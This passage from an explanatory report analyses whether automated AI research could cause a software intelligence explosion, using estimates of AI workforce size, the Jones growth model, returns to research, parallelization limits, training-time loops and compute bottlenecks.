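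The number is so large because models are trained on so much text. A person processing 288,000 tokens a day would need more than 140,000 years to get through 15 trillion. Hardware that can process all that text in three months can run the equivalent of a very large staff.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes a much bolder version of this claim from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. He wrote that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be true if, for instance, training took 10^30 operations and each copy needed 10^14 operations per second. The example above yields only about 400,000 worker-years because its training run is far smaller relative to the computation needed to run a copy.

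Even 1.7 million is probably too high for this cluster, since the calculation assumes that chips generate text as efficiently as they train. In training, a chip can process many tokens of a text at once. When generating text, a model produces tokens one at a time and must keep fetching its parameters from memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by operations per second. The *Compute Forecast* from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* similarly uses memory speed to count research agents.

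The calculation also leaves out reading. Agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, repeatedly reread their instructions, files and earlier work. In figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the agents' tokens were rereading. A system can save its intermediate results to reduce the computation needed for rereading, but the saved results take up memory, which is already scarce.

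AI systems doing research would also need chips for their experiments. But a leading developer has far more chips than it uses to train its newest model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs.

### Published estimates of the AI workforce

The least certain number in the calculation is how many tokens equal a day's work. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, close to the figure used above. The second uses software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for eight hours of work. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, which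 equals the work of 80 million people by the first method and 2.4 to 24 million by the second. Its combined estimate is 7 million.

Chan and colleagues started from 10 trillion tokens a day and used a benchmark of AI research problems on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. But a model may not do in eight hours what a good researcher would. The estimate also assumes that an AI with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's models.

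*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory shipments to estimate how many chips the whole industry could produce from 2025 to 2027, then estimates how many agents each chip could run at once. Agents can work nights and weekends, so each supplies the hours of about four full-time employees.

| Estimate | Hardware | A day's work | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
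| Example above | One training cluster | 288,000 tokens | 1.7 million |
| Example above, with GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | One training cluster | 0.8–8 million tokens | 60,000–600,000 |
| Epoch AI, from brain estimates | OpenAI's chips for running models | 10^15 operations per second | About 100,000 |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | OpenAI's chips for running models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens | 7 million (0.4–300 million) |
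| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models | 50,000 to 5 million tokens | 2–200 million |
| Li and Bye, top models | AI chips made in 2025–2027 | Hours worked, not tokens | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, cheaper models | AI chips made in 2025–2027 | Hours worked, not tokens | 8 billion |

These ranges are very wide, but even the lowest figure is large compared with the present research workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers employ about 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. It also cites forecasts that imply OpenAI's compute will roughly quadruple during 2026, so estimates based on its 2025 chips are already out of date.

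However, a large workforce doesn't guarantee proportionately fast progress. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Running fewer copies at higher speed may partly solve this, but chips limit how fast a single stream of text can be generated.

### Models that reason at length

The main objection to these large numbers is that AI has become more expensive to use. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before answering, which can take many times more computing per task. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies this objection to Karnofsky's estimate, considering the possibility that the first human-level AI would cost as much to run as the most expensive setting of o3, an early OpenAI reasoning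 model. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) likewise concludes that a rapid shift towards using more computing when models are run would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

If each task took a hundred times more computation, the number of workers in the example would fall from 1.7 million to 17,000. In the terms of the 2010 argument, h would rise a hundredfold and the first AI would be closer to the soft, early case. If human-level work took nearly all of a developer's chips, there would be no overhang.

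The strength of this objection depends on when the model does its extra reasoning. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes reasoning for a user's request from reasoning during training. If a model must reason at length for every request, a developer can serve fewer copies at once. But a developer can let a model reason at length on many problems and then train the next model on the results, which may let it reach similar answers with less reasoning. Some published estimates already account for the extra reasoning. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so its token use on METR's tasks includes that reasoning, although a harder job might require far more.

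The other reply is that high costs don't last. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. A task that starts out a hundred times too expensive would become affordable in about two years if the price fell ninefold each year, or in about eight months if it fell 900-fold.

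Part of the fall in prices comes from new chips and would stop if the chip factories closed. Chips are improving especially quickly at running agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates from chip sales that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. But Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the price fall to software. They calculate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would enlarge the artificial workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. So even if expensive reasoning makes the artificial workforce small at first, that workforce could soon grow much larger.

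## When software progress would feed on itself

If no new chips were made, AI progress would accelerate only while the AI workforce grew faster than improvements became harder to find. Eth and Davidson of Forethought illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so the workforce keeps doubling, but more and more slowly. If the second halving instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, the workforce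 would become infinite after eight months. The doublings speed up only if each needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The Jones model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the way research drives growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of software, such as the hours of human-level research that a given amount of computing yields, and let E be research effort. The growth rate of A is then

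(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall speed. λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

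Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort equals the compute available, c, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so E = cA. Substituting this gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θc^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Having more chips would make progress faster from the start but wouldn't change this condition.

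Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). Suppose β = 1, so that r equals λ. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87). If the first doubling takes a month, the first ten take 5.8 months and make the software about a thousand times more efficient, and an infinite series of doublings would finish in 7.7 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the first ten take about 20 months.

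These figures depend on β as well as on r. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is 1/1.2, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and the series ends after 9.2 months.

Progress continues for a time even when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. It says this is very roughly comparable to what better software, better chips and higher spending now achieve together in a year. An r below 1 rules out a lasting acceleration, but it could still allow dangerous progress within a year.

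### Estimates from past research

Nobody can yet observe fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research by humans. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort also grows, the extra effort must just offset the increasing difficulty. In Jones's equation, r then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, r is 1.5.

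The most detailed data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how much each version adds to its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, just over one standard error below 1, so the true value could well be above 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate the most weight because the data are good, but a chess program may not improve in the same way as a language model.

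For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so each estimate rests on a single data point. It measured research effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. All four estimates were above 1, but not by enough to rule out a value below 1. Two of them also don't measure the relevant kind of efficiency, which is how many more copies of a finished model the same chips could run. The computer vision estimate is based on the computing power needed to train a system, and the estimate for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) is based on the amount of data needed.

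Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated in 2025 that r is 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09). Tadepalli compares these with other published figures, including Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for computer vision. The language-model interval is the only one of these that lies entirely above 1. But Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers in the field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which researchers developed for computer vision.

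Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimated levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Research in general has a much lower r. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) put it at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. With r at 0.32 and λ at 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. Davidson's estimate for computing hardware is much higher, with an r of about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns that this may be too high.

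| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | – | Bloom and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI; range from Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI's figure, in Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden, in Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
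| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI's figure, in Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI's figure, in Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI's figure, in Forethought |
| Graphics chips | About 5 | – | Davidson, in Forethought |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which is higher than most estimates because they allow for improvements in what AI can do, which measures of efficiency largely leave out. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if compute for experiments stays fixed. Most of the evidence for software therefore points to values fairly close to 1, the value that separates acceleration from a slowdown, and the measurements are too rough to show which side of 1 AI research is on.

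### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks research will keep getting harder and that this will stop the feedback loop. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Handing the work to AI would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher. Thorstad accepts that progress could continue for a few steps, but even a slight decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

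The Jones model already includes this decline, in β. Its effect depends on how it compares with the growth in effort, and Thorstad's chip example shows how different the two can be. To keep chips doubling every two years for 43 years, the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Chips doubled about 21.5 times in that period. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, the same as Davidson's estimate. So research can become much harder and still return several doublings for each doubling of effort.

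Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long a high r would last. Every estimate of r describes a period of past research, but an intelligence explosion needs r to stay high while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. Rapid growth in other quantities has often levelled off. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

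Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall, reaching zero when software is as good as fixed hardware allows, but disagrees about how soon. Suppose r starts at 1.2. If it falls by 0.1 each time efficiency doubles, it reaches 1 after two doublings, and the acceleration ends with software four times as efficient. If it falls by 0.02 each time, the acceleration lasts for ten doublings, making software about a thousand times as efficient. We cannot tell from the historical estimates which case is more realistic.

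Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord shows that whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so a steady rise of 100 points a year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. There is no agreed scale for intelligence that would settle which measure is right. In the Jones model, A stands for the efficiency of AI workers rather than their intelligence, so this problem doesn't arise.

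### Why counting copies can mislead

With A defined this way, the model describes what Ord calls a "labour explosion", in which better software lets the chips run more and more AI researchers, but the researchers never become cleverer. Tadepalli's example of first-year students outdoing Alec Radford shows the weakness of this approach. Some research may require an insight that no number of weaker researchers would reach, just as adding slower runners to a race does not improve the winning time.

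Counting copies overestimates AI's contribution while AI lacks some ability that research needs, but may underestimate that contribution once AI surpasses the best humans. Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more than adding copies.

Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. It divides AI research into many tasks and assumes a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, with better work counted as more work. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of work on one cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well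 work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only humans can do limit total research. If AI can do half of the tasks, with free and unlimited labour, and all the humans move to the other half, total research still cannot exceed about six times what humans would manage without AI. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. The ceiling depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research; Tadepalli takes the value from a model of AI's effect on the economy. If σ were zero, so that no task could make up for any other, the ceiling at 90% would be only ten times. Thorstad gives the same limit for speeding up an algorithm when only nine-tenths of it can run faster.

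If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the number of AI systems doing research stays the same. The developer has to spread them over more tasks, and a fixed workforce cannot keep up as new ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough. Suppose that a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The two conditions are

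λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

The first condition is the usual one on r, applied to the cost of running AI. The second is easier to meet when σ is close to 1, because other work can then more easily make up for the tasks AI cannot do.

### How close the two conditions are

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives 1.07 for the first condition. That means each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to double research effort again.

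Tadepalli measures capability with METR's "time horizon". An AI with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to extra computing. From the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives 3.45 for the second condition, well above the threshold.

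Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and the harder of the two to measure. Tadepalli averages four estimates of its growth. The most heavily weighted, based on the falling price of reaching a given score on a science test, would by itself give a value of about 1.36. The lowest, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, would give about 0.1. The measure of research effort matters just as much. Counting compute for experiments alongside staff lowers Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.8. Using the number of staff across the whole AI sector, which has grown by only about 23% a year, would raise it to about 4.4.

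To see how this uncertainty affects the result, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

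The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are also noisy, describe past AI development, and cover different periods for different inputs. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also gives no special role to AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which could cause one. Finally, it assumes humans always keep some tasks. Under full automation, nothing would depend on human labour, and only a condition like the first would remain.

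*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* studies the present, when people still do much of the work. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It tentatively calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

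### Limits on working in parallel

In the Jones model, λ can reduce how much extra researchers speed up progress, but it never caps the speed. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in research effort still makes progress a thousand times faster, so a year's advances take about nine hours. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

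AI research has similar limits. Some steps in a training run or an experiment cannot begin until others have finished. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they do not make any single experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers also need a million useful tasks and a way to combine the results.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up their work and put it back together. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. Research then advances only as fast as the scarcer input allows, whether that is researchers or the technology for using them at once. If this technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the Jones model's result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology overall, an explosion still occurs, but a slower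 one. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

This makes the estimates of r less favourable to an explosion. In Trammell's model, an explosion still can't happen if r is below 1, but a value above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data are little help in estimating the missing quantity.

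AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. Every copy can start with the same knowledge, and copies can exchange code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over research. But identical copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers to differ more in how they think than humans do.

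Trammell proposes testing the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much larger it could get with better coordination tools.

### Training time and the length of each loop

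Jones's equation also assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But much of the benefit arrives only after a new model has been trained, which takes months.

Ord examines what difference the delay makes. In the Jones model, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity on a finite date, but this results from the form of the equation and is not true of all accelerating growth. If A instead follows dA/dt = A log A, its growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date. This is the "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil expected.

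Infinity is even harder to reach if progress comes in separate steps. If every step takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite gains cannot add up to an infinite one. The steps must therefore shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. They do if each takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. But if they take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, so that the tenth takes a tenth as long as the first, the total time grows without limit and A remains finite on every date, however large the finite gain at each step.

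No argument in this debate depends on AI becoming infinitely capable, and progress can still be very fast when training time is fixed. Suppose that training always takes three months, other work takes no time, and each new model is four times as efficient as the last. Efficiency then grows 256-fold in a year. At the current pace, which Forethought puts at one doubling about every six months, the same gain would take about four years. If each model also brought a larger gain than the one before, progress would keep accelerating even though the training time never changed.

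Forethought expects developers to find ways round the delay caused by training time. They could improve an existing model through fine-tuning or better scaffolding, or use efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency rises thirtyfold, a developer could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Repeating this would bring training times towards zero. Developers would have a strong incentive to do so, because during very fast progress a model that took months to train would soon be out of date. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it.

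However, any efficiency gain that a developer uses to finish training sooner cannot also be used to make the next model better. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how far training times could fall or how much the other methods could contribute.

If the loop has a minimum length, as Ord expects, an intelligence explosion would start at the exponential pace set by human researchers. The growth rate would climb as AI took over the work and shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, provided that each step still brought the same percentage gain. Growth would eventually level off as software approached its limits. The accelerating phase could compress years of progress into months without heading towards infinity.

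A developer in one phase could not easily tell what the next would be. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the Jones model would imply that it was heading for infinity. Ord shows that if the same pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but the measure would stay finite at every date. The risk does not depend on which kind of growth it is, because even a one-time, lasting tenfold speedup in research from automation would bring a decade of progress every year.

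## Whether research needs more compute for experiments

The Jones model in its simplest form treats labour as the only input to research. But to find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it and compare the result with the old method, which takes compute. Without new chips, AI researchers must share the existing ones, however many researchers there are. Better planning gets more out of each test, but only up to a point. Progress then slows, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones need more tests. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software explosion, though he considers one plausible.

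Tests could become scarce if AI greatly increased the number of researchers but not the compute they share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If the 10% had gone to a single large run, the 90% would have been enough for 900 tests, each using 1% of that run's compute. By this rough calculation, a million AI researchers sharing the same experiment compute would get about one such test a year for every 1,100 of them.

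### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today. The pace of software progress, Y, is then

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and Davidson gives them equal weight (α = 0.5). The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1.

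Suppose compute stays at today's level (K = 1) and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

If ρ is −0.4, the maximum pace of progress is 2^2.5, or nearly 6 times today's. If ρ is −0.2, it is 2^5, or 32 times. More AI researchers, or cleverer ones, could not exceed these limits. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), which has no ceiling, although with K fixed, a hundred times the labour makes progress only ten times faster.

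| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | None |

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

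A ceiling on research effort eventually ends the acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find. In the Jones equation with r = 1.2 and λ = 1, if research effort could not exceed 5.7 times today's level even with unlimited labour, progress would fall back to today's pace once software had become 8 times as efficient. With a ceiling of 32 times today's level, that would happen once software had become 64 times as efficient. The first result fits a claim by Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes, that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

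### How good a guide factories are

Epoch AI based its claim on a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100.

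Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero for AI research. One is that the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't show that the true value is higher.

Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly has twice the workers can't do much with them at first, but can reorganise over the years. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. However, they would have to learn which small experiments predict the results of compute-heavy ones, and checking that requires running some compute-heavy experiments.

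The economic estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but if they assumed unchanged compute, their answer implies that better staff alone would speed up progress about as much as ρ = −0.4 allows for unlimited labour.

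Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He argues that unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from such changes, and has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. This is a judgement about what good researchers could do, and Davidson allows that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

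Finally, AI can improve by several routes, and some, such as better scaffolding, need few compute-heavy experiments. The production function assumes all research needs compute, but a developer could concentrate on whichever route needs the least. That helps only if those routes can improve AI enough, and Ord doubts that scaffolding can.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion. The table suggests that even ρ = −0.2 would matter fairly early, since with a thousand times the labour, progress is three times slower than at ρ = 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI put the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range even though Ho expects strong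 compute bottlenecks.

### Cheaper experiments on the same chips

Another of Davidson's replies challenges the assumption that K is fixed. Researchers need experiments, and compute is only what they use to run them. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Better software then increases both inputs. If software efficiency, A, multiplies labour and experiments equally, research effort is

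F(AK, AL) = A × F(K, L).

Doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, the same condition as when research needs only labour.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative. Developers usually use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, not to reduce compute. If the largest run still fills the same cluster for three months, a test at 1% of its size needs as many chip-hours as before. Better algorithms then improve both equally but don't let developers run more tests.

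Davidson offers two responses. First, researchers might learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller and smaller tests. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier. The sceptic's argument seems to imply that this would have slowed algorithmic progress, but progress had not slowed.

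Josephson (2025) replies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that experiments now considered small use far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small beside a full training run, but it may be large enough to reveal which ideas will work at full scale. The past decade therefore shows that developers can manage without many full-size experiments, but not that they could have managed without growing compute. The number of researchers also grew rapidly, which may have made up for the shortage of large tests.

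A developer with a fixed supply of chips could also stop making its largest models more capable for a while and use each efficiency gain to reduce the compute that models of the same ability need. Tests would then take less compute too, and the developer could run more AI workers. Later, it could use its improved methods in a full-size training run. This would postpone the need for large tests, but the developer would still have to find out whether methods developed on small models worked on a large one.

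### What four companies bought

Companies' past choices offer some evidence about whether labour can replace compute. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are easy to exchange, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with the equation

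ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w their wage and p the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2.58, a company will use about six times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, it will not change the ratio at all.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They measured the price of compute by what cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using. They took each company's training compute from Epoch AI's database and assumed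 that research compute was always a third of it, the ratio The Information, a news outlet, reported for OpenAI in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways and got opposite results. The first uses compute itself as the input. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests.

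| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The brackets contain standard errors. An elasticity of 2.58 means that labour can easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. If the elasticity is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even a fixed human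 staff could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, because the later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 has experiments using nine times as much compute as final training, though the two sources may define research differently. If compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the first estimate, but it changed it completely. The first estimate also falls slightly below 1 with a different measure of compute prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls these findings inconclusive.

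### Correcting the returns to research

Even if there is no ceiling, a fixed supply of experiments makes acceleration harder. Ho and Whitfill work out the effect for ρ = 0. If compute's share of research is s, research effort is

F = K^s × L^(1−s).

When K is fixed and the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, effort grows only as A^(1−s). Acceleration then requires (1 − s)r, rather than r alone, to be above 1.

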